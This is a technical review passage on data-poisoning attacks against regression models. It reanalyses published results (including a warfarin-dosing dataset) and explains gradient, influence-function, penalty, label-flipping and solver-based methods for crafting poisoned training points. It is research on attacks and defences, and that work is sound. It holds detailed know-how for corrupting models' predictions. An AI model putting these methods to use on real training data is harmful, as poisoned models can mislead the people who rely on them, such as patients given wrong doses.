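### Data and procedure

| Data set | Records available | Features before encoding | Features after encoding | Response |
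|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 5,700 patients | 67 | 167 | dose of the anticoagulant warfarin |
| Loans | 887,383 loans | 75 | 89 | interest rate |
| House prices | 1,460 houses | 81 | 275 | sale price |

The warfarin records include genetic data and other medication. Following common practice with this data set, Jagielski and colleagues kept only patients whose blood-clotting measure (the INR) was between 2 and 3, the target range for most people who take the drug. The loans come from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club. The paper lists the interest rate both as a feature and as the response. This is probably a slip, because a linear model given the interest rate as a feature would predict it perfectly, but the paper reports a high error on this data even without an attack.

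To make the three comparable, the researchers used 1,400 records from each. They split these into thirds, as described earlier, and measured the attack's success by test error averaged over five runs.

The poisoning rates run from 4% to 20% in steps of four percentage points. With about 467 clean training records, a 20% rate means about 117 poisoning points if it is measured as a share of the final training set. The paper's section on defences, however, gives the same percentages for the ratio of added to clean points, which would make it about 93. It is unclear from the text which definition the experiments used.

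Jagielski and colleagues give detailed attack results only for ridge and LASSO, which they chose as the most popular models. They report no comparable figures for OLS or the elastic net, although they say in the introduction that they will evaluate all four.

### Results on house prices and loans

The table shows the test errors that the paper reports for some versions of the attack on LASSO, with the two data sets side by side and BGD in the first row.

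| Starting response | Optimised | Objective | House error at 12%, 16%, 20% | Loan error at 12%, 16%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-y$ | features | training | 0.034, 0.047, 0.054 | 0.026, 0.027, 0.027 |
| rounded | features | training | 0.080, 0.145, 0.172 | 0.028, 0.032, 0.033 |
| $1-y$ | both | training | 0.040, 0.047, 0.052 | 0.026, 0.027, 0.029 |
| rounded | both | training | 0.080, 0.145, 0.172 | 0.029, 0.0316, 0.032 |
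| $1-y$ | both | validation | 0.369, 0.369, 0.369 | not printed |
| rounded | both | validation | not printed | 0.030, 0.0338, 0.0376 |

At a 20% poisoning rate, the mean squared error on house prices is 0.054 under BGD and 0.369 under the best attack. Prices are scaled to between 0 and 1, so the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) rises from 23% to 61% of the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive house. On the loans, the mean squared error rises only from 0.027 to 0.0376, and the typical error from 16% to 19% of the range of interest rates.

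Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the loan data are hard to poison because they are far from linear. When honest points lie close to a plane, a poisoning point can be much further from it than any of them, but this is harder when the honest points are already scattered. Jagielski and colleagues also mention the number of records per feature, which may matter as much. In an OLS model, the leverage of a training point measures how strongly it can move the fit, and the leverages add up to the number of independent parameters. With 467 training records, the average leverage is at most about 0.6 for the house-price data, which have 275 features, and 0.2 for the loan data, which have 89. These figures are too high for LASSO, which uses fewer features than OLS, but individual records probably still have more influence on the house-price model.

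### Which decision made the difference

Starting from rounded responses strengthens the attack. With everything else as in BGD, it raises the house-price error at a 20% poisoning rate from 0.054 to 0.172, and the loan error from 0.027 to 0.033.

Optimising the response raises the error much less than Jagielski and colleagues claim. In the rows that differ only in whether the response is optimised, all of which use the training objective, the largest increase is from 0.034 to 0.040, and three of the errors fall slightly. With rounded starts on house prices, the errors are identical with and without optimising the response at all three rates. This would happen if each response already lay at a bound and the gradient pushed it past, because clipping would then put it back.

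Jagielski and colleagues nevertheless write that optimising the response "plays a large role". Their example is the attack that reaches 0.369, but that attack also uses a different objective from BGD. Neither table gives the error for an attack that optimises only the features under the validation objective, which is needed to isolate the effect of optimising the response. For ridge regression on the loan data, the most effective attack did not optimise the response.

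Changing the objective has the largest effect in the tables. Maximising validation error instead of training error, with the same initialisation and optimised variables, raises the house-price error from 0.052 to 0.369, a factor of about seven. The increase is much smaller on the loan data, at 17.5% for LASSO and 30.4% for ridge.

One possible reason is that an attacker who uses the validation error also sees 467 more clean records. Another is that, with so many features, the weights can change a lot without changing the training predictions much. Neither can be the whole explanation, because the training objective worked better for ridge regression on the same house-price data.

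The figure of 0.369 is odd because it is the same to three decimals at 12%, 16% and 20%, although the attacker has almost twice as many points at the highest rate as at the lowest. Every other house-price attack in the table gets markedly stronger over the same range. The ascent may have reached a limit that adding points cannot raise, but Jagielski and colleagues do not comment on this. They published their code, so a rerun could show whether the plateau is real. Until then, the figure is a weak basis for a general claim about how much better the new attack is.

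### The factors of 6.83 and 155.7

The paper's main comparison between attacks, a 6.83-fold improvement over BGD, comes from this plateau, since $0.369/0.054\approx6.83$. According to the text, the attack that achieved this improvement starts from rounded responses, but the table of errors and the table of winning versions both list an attack that starts from $1-y$, so the text is almost certainly wrong here.

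The paper also presents a ratio of 6.83 as the best case, but the same table contains a larger one. At a 12% poisoning rate, BGD reaches only 0.034, and the winning attack's 0.369 is nearly 11 times as much. The advantage shrinks at higher rates because BGD improves while the winning attack does not.

Jagielski and colleagues also report that OptP could raise the error to 155.7 times that of the original, unpoisoned model, but they do not name the data set or the type of model. House prices under LASSO are a plausible candidate, because dividing OptP's error of 0.369 by 155.7 gives a clean error of 0.0024, or a typical error of about 5% of the price range. If so, BGD had already multiplied the clean error by about 23.

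Other ratios in the paper are much lower. Jagielski and colleagues report a factor of 19.74 for LASSO on the warfarin data in the later text, and 60.22 for ridge on house prices in an earlier preprint.

Ratios like these depend heavily on the clean model's error. Halving that error doubles the ratio even if the poisoned model's error stays the same. The paper defines success as the difference between the poisoned and clean test errors, which does not have this problem, but its summary figures are all ratios.

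According to a footnote in the later text, an earlier version had a programming error in TRIM, the paper's own defence, which made it look better than it was. The error does not affect the attacks, and their tables are the same before and after the correction. The published conference paper still has the old defence figures.

### Warfarin doses

To show what the errors mean in practice, Jagielski and colleagues calculated how much the predicted warfarin dose changes after an OptP attack at a 20% poisoning rate. They write in the introduction that the doses of 75% of patients change by "an average of 93.49%". But in their table, 93.49% is the change at the 25th percentile, so three quarters of patients have a change of at least that size, and their average change must be higher.

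| Share of patients | Dose changes by at least (ridge) | Dose changes by at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.54% | 37.20% |
| 75% | 87.50% | 93.49% |
| 50% | 150.99% | 139.31% |
| 25% | 274.18% | 224.08% |
| 10% | 459.63% | 358.89% |

The table shows larger changes than the text describes. The text repeats the same mistake in giving 139.31% as the average change for half of the patients, when it is the smallest change in that half. It also gives 359% as the maximum for the worst-affected tenth, but this is the smallest change in that group under LASSO, and the corresponding figure for ridge is even higher. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the paper reports a change of 75.06% for half of the patients.

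A dose can fall by more than 100% only if the model predicts a negative dose, which a linear model can do. Unless that happens, at least half of the patients would receive more than double their original dose.

Relative changes make the effect look largest for patients on small doses. An extra 30 mg a week almost triples a dose of 15.5 mg, the 10th percentile in this data, but adds only 57% to a dose of 52.5 mg, the 90th. The study also measures only the model's predictions, so the table does not show how many patients would be harmed. A doctor would probably question a recommendation of four or five times the usual dose. Smaller errors, of perhaps 30%, might be more dangerous because they are easier to miss.

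### Speed, and where StatP wins

StatP was thousands of times faster than OptP. On the house price data, OptP took about 337 seconds for ridge and 408 seconds for LASSO, while StatP produced the same number of points in about a tenth of a second. For LASSO on the loan data, OptP took about 160 seconds and StatP about a hundredth of a second.

The times for OptP appear to cover one version of the attack. Running all eight to find the best would take about an hour on the house-price data, and tuning the step size would take longer still. An attacker preparing a single attack could easily spend that long. Ridge took almost as long as LASSO, even though its closed-form solution allows the much faster updates described earlier, so a better implementation could probably save most of the 337 seconds.

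OptP usually does more damage than StatP, as expected, because it uses the training data and the model's parameters. But StatP beat it by 11% for LASSO on the loan data, and the two were about equal for ridge on the loan and warfarin data.

StatP won by a wider margin in an experiment reported only in the appendix. To check their version of the baseline, Jagielski and colleagues ran it in Xiao and colleagues' setting, training on 300 PDF files and testing on 5,000, from a collection of harmless and malicious files. BGD and OptP performed alike, as they should when the response is a class label. StatP did 40% better than both for ridge regression.

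Jagielski and colleagues explain this by saying that the ridge loss is convex and its maximum lies in the corners. As shown earlier, this holds for the responses when the features are fixed, but not in general for the features. More importantly, gradient ascent must have stopped well short of the best attack, since a method that neither computes a gradient nor retrains the model found a much better set of points.

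In the time one OptP attack takes, a white-box attacker could generate many StatP sets, retrain the model on each, and keep the most damaging set or use it as the starting point for OptP's gradient ascent. The paper does not test either idea.

In the appendix, Jagielski and colleagues also report that the baseline's effect was similar to what Xiao and colleagues had found, as evidence that their implementation was sound. This is a loose check, because they plot mean squared error there, whereas Xiao and colleagues had reported classification error.

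### Attacking without the real training set

In the black-box experiments, the attacker prepares the poisoning points using a substitute data set and then adds them to the real training set. The paper reports the ratio of the resulting error to the error from the white-box attack. A ratio below 1 means the attack caused less error because the attacker could not see the real data.

| Data set | OptP, LASSO | OptP, ridge | StatP, LASSO | StatP, ridge |
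|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 1.092 | 1.301 | 0.971 | 0.927 |
| Loans | 1.028 | 1.100 | 1.110 | 0.989 |
| House prices | 1.779 | 0.479 | 1.034 | 0.886 |

StatP's ratios stay within 11.4% of 1. This is unsurprising, because the attack uses only the mean and covariance of the training data, which are much the same in a substitute sample from the same source. According to the text, transferred OptP attacks on LASSO did 3% less damage than the originals, but in the table that figure is for StatP on the warfarin data. All three OptP ratios for LASSO are above 1.

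Transfer weakens the attack most for ridge regression on house prices, where the transferred points cause less than half the error that the original attack causes. Jagielski and colleagues leave this case to future work. If the same ratio applies to the attack that multiplied the clean error by 60.22, the transferred points would still multiply it by about 29.

For LASSO on the same data, the black-box attacker, who had not seen the training set, caused 78% more error than the white-box attacker, who had. Missing information cannot make the best possible attack stronger, because a white-box attacker could test the black-box attacker's points on the real training set and use them if they worked better. Assuming that both attacks faced the same training data, the white-box attack therefore caused at most about 56% of the error it could have caused.

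Some of the gap could be chance. The researchers averaged over five runs and reported no measure of spread, and the attack maximises validation error, not the test error that the ratios compare. This might explain a ratio of 1.028, but it is less likely to explain 1.779. As with StatP's win on the PDF files, the most likely explanation is that gradient ascent stopped at a poor local maximum.

These experiments are therefore good evidence that an attacker can do great damage without the real training set, at least with a substitute sample from the same source. They are much weaker evidence about how much seeing the real set helps, because the white-box attack used for comparison was not close to the strongest available. A better optimiser might widen the gap between the two attackers or improve both equally.

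## Cheaper approximations to the optimal attack

The exact gradient attack requires fully training the model and solving a linear system at every step, which is impractical for large neural networks. To avoid this work, attackers can approximate the gradient, solve a simpler problem instead, or choose points without working out how the learner will respond. Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, and there is little direct evidence on regression.

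### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the trained parameters would change if a point joined the training set. The attacker takes one linear step from the clean model instead of retraining. For OLS the step is

$$\theta^\star\approx\theta_0+(y_c-z_c^\top\theta_0)\,H_0^{-1}z_c .$$

The exact update, given earlier, divides the same step by $1+h$, where $h$ is the point's leverage. Leaving out the division overstates the parameter shift by a factor of $1+h$. This error is small for a typical point in a large data set, but larger for the most damaging points, which tend to have high leverage.

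In the one-point example, the point $(1,0)$ has $h=0.8$. The influence function predicts a slope of 0.2 and a validation error of 0.64, whereas retraining gives 0.556 and 0.198. It can also rank candidate points wrongly. In the version with halved responses, an attacker who maximises the estimate picks a corner, where the true error is 0.049, although the point at $x=0.656$ gives 0.069. The estimates for several points add up, so the predicted slope for ten copies of $(1,0)$ is $-7$, whereas the true slope is 0.11.

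For deletion, the influence function instead understates the effect of removing high-leverage points, because the exact formula for removing a point divides by $1-h$.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used influence functions to attack image classifiers. They differentiated the influence with respect to the training point's features, which gives the same formula as the hypergradient. If the attacker retrains after every move, this gradient is exact, and any reduction in computation has to come from how the attacker solves the linear system. An iterative solver needs only Hessian-vector products, which software can compute without storing the Hessian. Stopping the solver early saves more time, but the resulting error is usually largest in the directions where the training loss is flattest, which are also the directions where a poisoning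 point can move the parameters furthest.

### Differentiating a shortened training run

Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017) introduced back-gradient optimisation, in which the attacker does not wait for training to converge. The attacker runs $T$ steps of gradient descent, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta_t)$, and treats $\theta_T$ as the trained model. The chain rule then leads back through the run. Starting from $u=\nabla_\theta F(\theta_T)$ and $s=0$, the attacker repeats two updates for $t=T-1,\dots,0$:

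$$s\leftarrow s-\eta\Bigl(\frac{\partial\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta_t)}{\partial x_c}\Bigr)^{\!\top}u,\qquad u\leftarrow u-\eta\,\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal L(\theta_t)\,u .$$

At the end, $s$ is the gradient of the validation error with respect to the point. The attacker never solves a linear system, and the training loss need not be convex. Ordinary reverse-mode differentiation stores every $\theta_t$. For ten million parameters and 100 steps, that is a billion numbers, or about 4 GB. Back-gradient optimisation saves this memory by running the descent steps in reverse to recover the earlier parameters.

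When training is stopped early, the gradient is that of a partly trained model and can point the wrong way. In the one-point example, take the poisoning point $(0.5,0.8)$ and let the learner start from $w=0$ with $\eta=0.1$. Full training gives a slope of 1.1, above the clean slope of 1, so the attacker should raise the response. After 20 steps the slope is only 0.966, so the computed derivative with respect to the response is $-0.020$ instead of $0.067$, and the attacker lowers the response. By luck, this leads towards $(1,0)$, the better of the two maxima. After 30 steps the derivative has the right sign but only half its true size.

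The 2017 experiments were on classifiers, including small neural networks. In 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues applied reverse-mode differentiation to regression, using 30 to 70 training steps for linear models. They chose it to avoid complete retraining, but retraining a linear model takes little computation anyway. On their loan data, with 3,361 training records and 88 features, thirty steps forward and thirty back take about 36 million multiplications, while building and solving the exact system from scratch takes about 27 million.

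Their experiments also don't show how much the truncation weakens the attack. They tested each attack on a learner that trained for exactly the number of steps, and at the same step size, that the attacker had assumed. The linear models also all started from zero weights, so the gradient was exact for them. The attack might do less damage to a learner that trains to convergence.

### Letting the stationarity condition slip

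In a penalty method, the attacker varies the points and the parameters together and pays a price for parameters that training would not produce. The attacker maximises

$$F(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\bigl\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where the second term is zero when $\theta$ satisfies the stationarity condition. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, alternate between several steps on the parameters and one on the points. Once the gradient of the whole expression is small enough, they multiply $\gamma$ by 1.1 and tighten the tolerance by a tenth.

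The method avoids both retraining the model and solving the linear system. If $\theta$ is stationary for the penalised objective, then $\gamma\nabla_\theta\mathcal L$ equals the inverse Hessian times $\nabla_\theta F$, which is the vector the attacker would otherwise have to solve for. The gradient of the penalised objective with respect to the poisoning points therefore has exactly the form of the hypergradient. The method's running time grows with the number of training steps, as in reverse-mode differentiation, but its memory use does not.

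However, the attacker evaluates that gradient at the penalised parameters, which differ from those the learner will end up with. At $(1,0)$ in the example, with the mean squared error as training loss, the trained slope is 0.556, while the penalised slope is 0.512 when $\gamma=10$ and $-3$ when $\gamma=1$. When $\gamma$ is below about 0.89, there is no finite solution, because the validation error grows faster than the penalty. An attacker on regression therefore has to start with a large enough $\gamma$, which is unnecessary when minimising a convex objective.

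The same feature weakens the theory. Mehra and Hamm quote a classical theorem under which the penalised solutions approach a true optimum, but it requires the outer objective, written as something to minimise, to be convex in the parameters, and the negative of a squared error is concave. Their own theorem does not need convexity, but it guarantees only first-order conditions, which harmless points can also satisfy. They study attacks that make an image classifier misclassify chosen images while keeping each poisoned image close to a clean one, so we can infer little from their work about raising the overall error of a regression model.

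### Choosing the damage first

Steering the learner towards harmful parameters $\theta_d$, as described earlier, also saves work, because fixing $\theta_d$ removes the learner's optimisation. For OLS the stationarity condition becomes

$$\sum_{c=1}^{p}\bigl(f(x_c;\theta_d)-y_c\bigr)z_c=H_0(\theta_0-\theta_d),$$

which has a known right-hand side and involves each point only through its own term. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022) developed an attack of this kind in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* and tested it on classifiers.

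To produce a slope of 0.9 in the example, the attacker solves $0.9x^2=0.125$ with the response at 0, which gives a point at about $(0.373,0)$. This point produces the target slope exactly but raises the error only to 0.01, about a twentieth of the error that the best single point causes. One point cannot produce a slope of 0.5, but the point that comes closest to satisfying the condition is $(1,0)$, which is the best attack. An attacker with more features would have to try many targets, for instance by training on several crudely poisoned data sets and keeping the most harmful models. Each target needs only one search for points, and the search requires no retraining.

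Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, simplified the problem differently, by bounding the damage. Their experiments too were on classifiers, but the argument carries over to OLS when the attacker maximises the error on the clean training data:

$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{i}\bigl(f(x_i;\theta^\star)-y_i\bigr)^2&\le\min_\theta\Bigl[\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\bigr)^2+\sum_c\bigl(f(x_c;\theta)-y_c\bigr)^2\Bigr]\\&\le\min_\theta\Bigl[\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\bigr)^2+p\max_{(x,y)}\bigl(f(x;\theta)-y\bigr)^2\Bigr].\end{aligned}$$

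The first step adds the poisoning points' own errors, which cannot be negative. The second lets the attacker choose the points after the learner has fixed $\theta$. The resulting problem is a convex minimisation, and its inner maximum is easy to find because the signs of the weights determine the largest and smallest predictions on the box. The result is an upper bound on the damage from any set of $p$ points.

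The upper bound can be loose. In the one-point example it is 1, while the worst attack raises the summed clean error only to 0.247. The minimax solution is also a poor guide to which point to add. At the learner's best slope, $w=1$, the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ tie for the largest error, although $(1,0)$ is the most damaging point in the square and $(0,1)$ has no effect. The cause is the first inequality, which counts errors on the poisoning points even though the model will never have to predict them.

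### Flipping responses

The crudest attacks do not solve the inner problem. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* introduces one called Flip, which needs only a substitute data set and the permitted range of the response. The attacker measures the distance from each record's response to the further end of the range and sorts the records by that distance, which is all the computation Flip requires. The attacker then copies the records with the largest distances, keeps their features and moves each copy's response to that further end.

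Apart from the selection, these are the rounded starting points that Jagielski and colleagues used for gradient ascent. In the one-point example the selection is enough, since Flip copies $(1,1)$ and produces $(1,0)$. With halved responses, it produces $(0.5,1)$, which gives an error of 0.0625. This is about nine tenths of the maximum and larger than the error from any corner. But Flip does not account for leverage, and in larger data sets many records with extreme responses may have unremarkable features.

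Copying features helps an attacker who must submit valid records, because the one-hot columns stay consistent. Goldblum and colleagues likewise observe that label flipping leaves no strange artefacts in the inputs. The responses do look strange, however, because every one is at an end of the range.

The paper's experiments cover 26 data sets and seven kinds of regression model. With 4% poisoning, the mean squared error of most models doubled. Tuning the hyperparameters by cross-validation on the poisoned data did not remove the damage. On the warfarin records, 2% of poisoning points raised the mean absolute error of ridge regression from 8.49 to 10.99, and 22% fewer patients received a predicted dose within 20% of the right one. Fifty-nine contributors assembled those records, so 2% is roughly one contributor's share.

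The main experiments do not include the gradient attack of Jagielski and colleagues. They show that an attack that needs very little computation does serious harm, but they do not measure how much more harm an attacker could do by optimising.

### Do linear classifiers need bilevel optimisation?

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, asked whether the two-level problem is worth solving when the target is a linear classifier. In their heuristic, BetaPoisoning, the attacker places a point where examples of one class are densest and labels it as another class. The attacker estimates the density from a substitute data set and never trains the target model. The attacker also shrinks the search by making each point a weighted sum of a few real examples. This means adjusting 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values for handwritten digits, or 30 instead of 3,072 for colour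 photographs.

At a 20% poisoning rate the time savings ranged from modest to enormous:

| Target and data | Gradient attack | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, digits 4 and 0 | 123 s | 11 s |
| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 261 s | 11 s |
| Support vector machine, frogs and ships | 116 s | 7 s |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 16,851 s | 9 s |

These figures are for the stronger of two levels of regularisation. Accuracy fell about as much as it did under the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak.

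The experiments by Cinà and colleagues show that a fast heuristic, BetaPoisoning, can match slower attacks, but not how far either falls short of the best attack. Cinà and colleagues describe the slower attacks as solving the bilevel problem exactly, and conclude that this class of problem does not need bilevel optimisation. However, those attacks follow gradients and can stop at a poor local maximum. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, a poisoning point does the most damage far from the dense region that BetaPoisoning chooses.

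The heuristic probably works poorly for linear regression, because a point in the dense middle of the data has little leverage, as in the earlier example with four clean points.

### Nopt: a better approximation or another problem?

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* keeps the gradient method of Jagielski and colleagues and changes the attacker's objective. Its attack, Nopt, maximises

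$$E=\left|\frac{L(D_o\cup D_p)}{L(D_o)}-\frac{N}{n}\right|,$$

where $D_o$ is the clean training set, $D_p$ the poisoning points and $L$ the summed training loss. If the added points resemble the clean ones, the loss grows in proportion to the number of points and $E$ is close to zero. The paper presents the inclusion of earlier poisoning points as the key difference from the 2018 attack. In fact the 2018 learner also trains on all the earlier points, as the paper itself acknowledges in its section on defences. What Nopt adds is their errors in the attacker's score.

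The paper reports these mean squared errors at a 20% poisoning rate, with the 2018 attack first and Nopt second:

| Data set | OLS | Ridge | LASSO | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.055, 0.07 | 0.07, 0.10 | 0.085, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.08 |
| Loans | 0.061, 0.081 | 0.043, 0.095 | 0.062, 0.094 | 0.032, 0.091 |
| Warfarin | 0.077, 0.10 | 0.134, 0.145 | 0.11, 0.14 | 0.031, 0.11 |
| Bike sharing | 0.04, 0.16 | 0.036, 0.15 | 0.049, 0.15 | 0.0413, 0.157 |

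Nopt scores higher in all 16 cases, by factors from 1.08 to 4.2. But the paper attributes this advantage to Nopt's effect on the error "on the training data set", which suggests that the score includes the poisoning points. If it does, the score measures what Nopt itself targets, and the figures need not reflect any harm to predictions. For example, the clean error on house prices under LASSO is 0.03. If the model's predictions for clean houses did not change and the poisoning points lay 0.62 from the fitted plane, the combined error would be $0.8\times0.03+0.2\times0.62^2\approx0.10$, which matches Nopt's result.

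At least one table must also be mislabelled, because a later table's errors for LASSO alone at rates of 4%, 12% and 20% match, on every data set, those given above for OLS, ridge and LASSO at 20%. The baseline looks weak too. Jagielski and colleagues reported an error of 0.369 for their attack on house prices under LASSO, over four times the 0.085 shown here. This undermines the claim that Nopt is stronger than the 2018 attack, though it does not prove the reverse, since the two studies used different training sets and perhaps different measures.

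The mathematics gives a clearer answer than the experiments. For OLS and one added point, let $e_0$ again be the point's distance from the clean fit and $h$ its leverage. The point raises the two sums of squared errors by

$$\underbrace{\frac{e_0^2}{1+h}}_{\text{clean and poisoning points}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{e_0^2\,h}{(1+h)^2}}_{\text{clean points only}} .$$

Both grow with the distance, but the first falls as leverage rises, because a point that pulls the plane towards itself ends up with a smaller error. The second rises with leverage as long as $h<1$, as shown earlier. An attacker who maximises the first therefore gives up influence over the model to get a worse fit at the added point, which is why the combined error in the one-point example was highest at the harmless point $(0,1)$.

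Nopt therefore solves a different and easier problem, since the attacker maximises the same quantity that the learner minimises. At the learner's optimum, a small change in the parameters leaves that quantity unchanged to first order, so the hypergradient reduces to the derivative of the poisoning point's own squared error, and no linear system is needed. The paper's formula instead omits the point's direct effect on the loss and keeps only the effect through the parameters, which is zero for OLS if $L(D_o)$ is the clean model's fixed loss.

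The absolute value also makes a harmless attack a local maximum. When every poisoning point lies exactly on the clean fit, the total loss does not grow and $E=N/n-1$, or 0.25 at a 20% poisoning rate. Any small move away from the fit lowers $E$.

The objective would make sense for an attacker who wants the model's owner to see a poor fit and lose confidence in the model, an aim the paper mentions. If the attacker wants the model to make bad predictions, the objective should measure error on clean data instead.

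### Neural-network regression

An attack that works on a linear model can fail on a more flexible one. StatP's corner points lie where there are few honest records, so a neural network can fit both those points and the honest data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, 10% of StatP points raised a network's mean squared error only from 0.051 to 0.055. Flip's points contradict honest records with the same or similar features, so the network cannot fit both. On the warfarin data, 2% of Flip points raised the network's mean absolute error from 10.05 to 12.33, an increase of 23%, compared with 29% for ridge.

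Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe their 2026 study as the first of optimal indiscriminate attacks on deep neural networks for regression. They use "optimal" to refer to the bilevel formulation, and acknowledge that their gradient method may find only a local optimum. Their networks have two hidden layers, of 32 and 8 units, and they differentiated through 90 or 100 training steps to optimise 120 or 252 poisoning points at a time. These points replaced clean records, up to 45% of the training set, so the attacker could remove clean data as well as add poisoned data.

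They present the experiments as evidence that the method scales. But the network for the loan data has only about 3,100 parameters, so an ordinary computer can store and factorise its Hessian. The experiments do show that reverse-mode differentiation works on a non-convex regression model, where the learner has no single best fit and the exact hypergradient may not be defined. Each batch on the loan data took 150 rounds of 90 training steps, or 13,500 steps forward and as many back. The main experiments compare versions of this attack with one another and do not include Flip, which sorts the records and flips the most extreme responses, so it is unclear whether the extra computation does more damage to a network than Flip would.

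## Solving the attack with global optimisation solvers

Gradient ascent gives the attacker a set of poisoning points and the damage they do, but doesn't show how much more damage a better set would do. A global solver searches for good attacks and also computes a dual bound, a proven upper limit on the damage any permitted attack could do. If the damage from the best attack found equals this bound, the solver has certified that attack as the worst case. For regression, researchers have reported such certificates only on toy problems, though their attempts have produced stronger attacks.

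### The ridge attack as one set of equations

Solvers accept equations and inequalities as constraints, but not the requirement that the learner minimise its loss. For ridge regression, the stationarity condition is an exact substitute because only the trained parameters satisfy it. The solver can then treat the poisoning points and the parameters as unknowns of a single problem.

Let $r_c$ be the amount by which the model's prediction at poisoning point $c$ exceeds that point's response. With the clean training error as the objective, the attacker maximises

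$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w^\top x_i+b-y_i)^2$$

over $x_c\in[0,1]^d$, $w$, $b$ and $r_c$, subject to

$$r_c=w^\top x_c+b-y_c\quad\text{for each }c,$$

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w^\top x_i+b-y_i)\,x_i+\sum_{c=1}^{p}r_c\,x_c+\frac{(n+p)\lambda}{2}\,w=0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}(w^\top x_i+b-y_i)+\sum_{c=1}^{p}r_c=0 .$$

The clean data are known numbers, so they contribute only linear terms to the constraints. The difficulty comes from the products of two unknowns, which multiply a poisoning feature by a weight in the first line and by $r_c$ in the second. Each feature of each poisoning point produces one product of each type, so 75 points with 50 features produce 7,500. Without the extra variables $r_c$, the equations would contain 187,500 products of three unknowns.

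These products make the constraints non-convex, so a point halfway between two valid solutions need not be valid. In the earlier example with one weight and one poisoning point, adding $(1,0)$ gives a slope of 0.556 and adding $(0,0)$ gives a slope of 1. The point halfway between these solutions is $(0.5,0)$ with a slope of 0.778, but training on $(0.5,0)$ gives a slope of 0.833. The attacker also maximises a convex function, which makes the problem harder.

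### Why the weights need finite bounds

The solver computes an upper bound by replacing each product of variables with a new variable and a set of linear inequalities that the true product always satisfies. This gives a relaxation, an easier problem that permits every real attack and some impossible ones, so its maximum is at least as high as the true maximum.

Take the product $z=wx$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and $w$ between $-W$ and $W$. Neither $x$ nor $W-w$ can be negative, so their product can't be either, which gives $z\le Wx$. The same argument at the other ends of the two ranges gives the rest of the inequalities that McCormick published in 1976:

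$$-Wx\le z\le Wx,\qquad w-W(1-x)\le z\le w+W(1-x).$$

At $w=0$ and $x=0.5$ the true product is 0, but the inequalities allow $z$ to be anything from $-W/2$ to $W/2$, which is $\pm0.5$ if $W=1$ and $\pm50$ if $W=100$. If the solver has no bound on $w$, then $z$ can take any value whenever $x$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The stationarity condition then no longer ties the weights to the data, and the upper bound can be infinite.

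The attack itself places no limits on the weights, so someone has to derive them. For ridge regression a short argument is enough. Let $F(w)$ be the mean squared error on the clean and poisoning points together, with the best intercept for each $w$. This function is convex, and its gradient at the trained weights is $-\lambda w$. Since a convex function lies above its tangents,

$$F(0)\ \ge\ F(w)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2\ \ge\ \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

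$F(0)$ is the variance of the responses, which is at most $\tfrac14$ when they lie between 0 and 1. So $\lVert w\rVert\le 1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$ whatever points the attacker adds. This bound is 5 for $\lambda=0.01$ and 50 for $\lambda=0.0001$. Costa and colleagues use the same tangent argument for logistic regression. A weak penalty allows a wide range for each weight, which makes the relaxation loose.

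### Branch and bound on the one-point example

The solver tightens a loose relaxation by branch and bound, which splits the range of a variable and bounds each part separately. In the inequalities above, the error at the middle of the box is proportional to the width of the range of $x$, so splitting that range into ten equal parts reduces the error from $\pm W/2$ to $\pm W/20$. The solver can discard any part where the upper bound on damage is lower than the damage from an attack it has already found.

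In the one-point example the constraints are $r=wx-y$ and $1.25(w-1)+xr=0$, which contain the products $wx$ and $xr$. The example has no penalty, but the clean data limit the slope. The learner's loss at the trained slope cannot exceed its loss at $w=1$, so $1.25(w-1)^2\le(x-y)^2\le1$ and the slope lies between 0.106 and 1.894.

Suppose a local search has found $(1,0)$, with a validation error of 0.198. The validation error depends only on the slope $w$, so for each range of $x$ the solver finds the smallest and largest slopes that the relaxation allows. When it splits the range, it keeps these values as the limits on $w$.

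| Range of the poisoning feature $x$ | Slopes the relaxation allows | Ceiling on the validation error | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.333 to 1.542 | 0.445 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.766 to 1.298 | 0.089 | discard |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.503 to 1.232 | 0.247 | split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | at least 0.676 | 0.105 | discard |
| 0.75 to 1 | at least 0.550 | 0.202 | split again |

After two splits, the solver has shown that no attack in the square can cause an error above 0.202, so $(1,0)$ is within about 2.4% of the worst case. It has also ruled out the weaker local maximum at $(0.427,1)$ without evaluating the error there.

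A realistic attack has thousands of coordinates instead of one. Halving the range of each of 2,100 feature values just once would create $2^{2100}$ regions. Solvers discard most regions early in favourable cases, but they are not guaranteed to do so, which is expected because a restricted version of the problem is NP-hard.

### Local solutions, all at once or in batches

*Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, by Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, first gave the single-level model to an off-the-shelf solver. It appeared as a technical report in 2021 and as a chapter in Springer's *Data Science and Optimization* in 2026. The attacker chooses the numerical features of the poisoning points to maximise a ridge-penalised learner's error on the clean training data. The responses stay fixed at their starting values, which are flipped and rounded as in the stronger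 versions of the 2018 attack.

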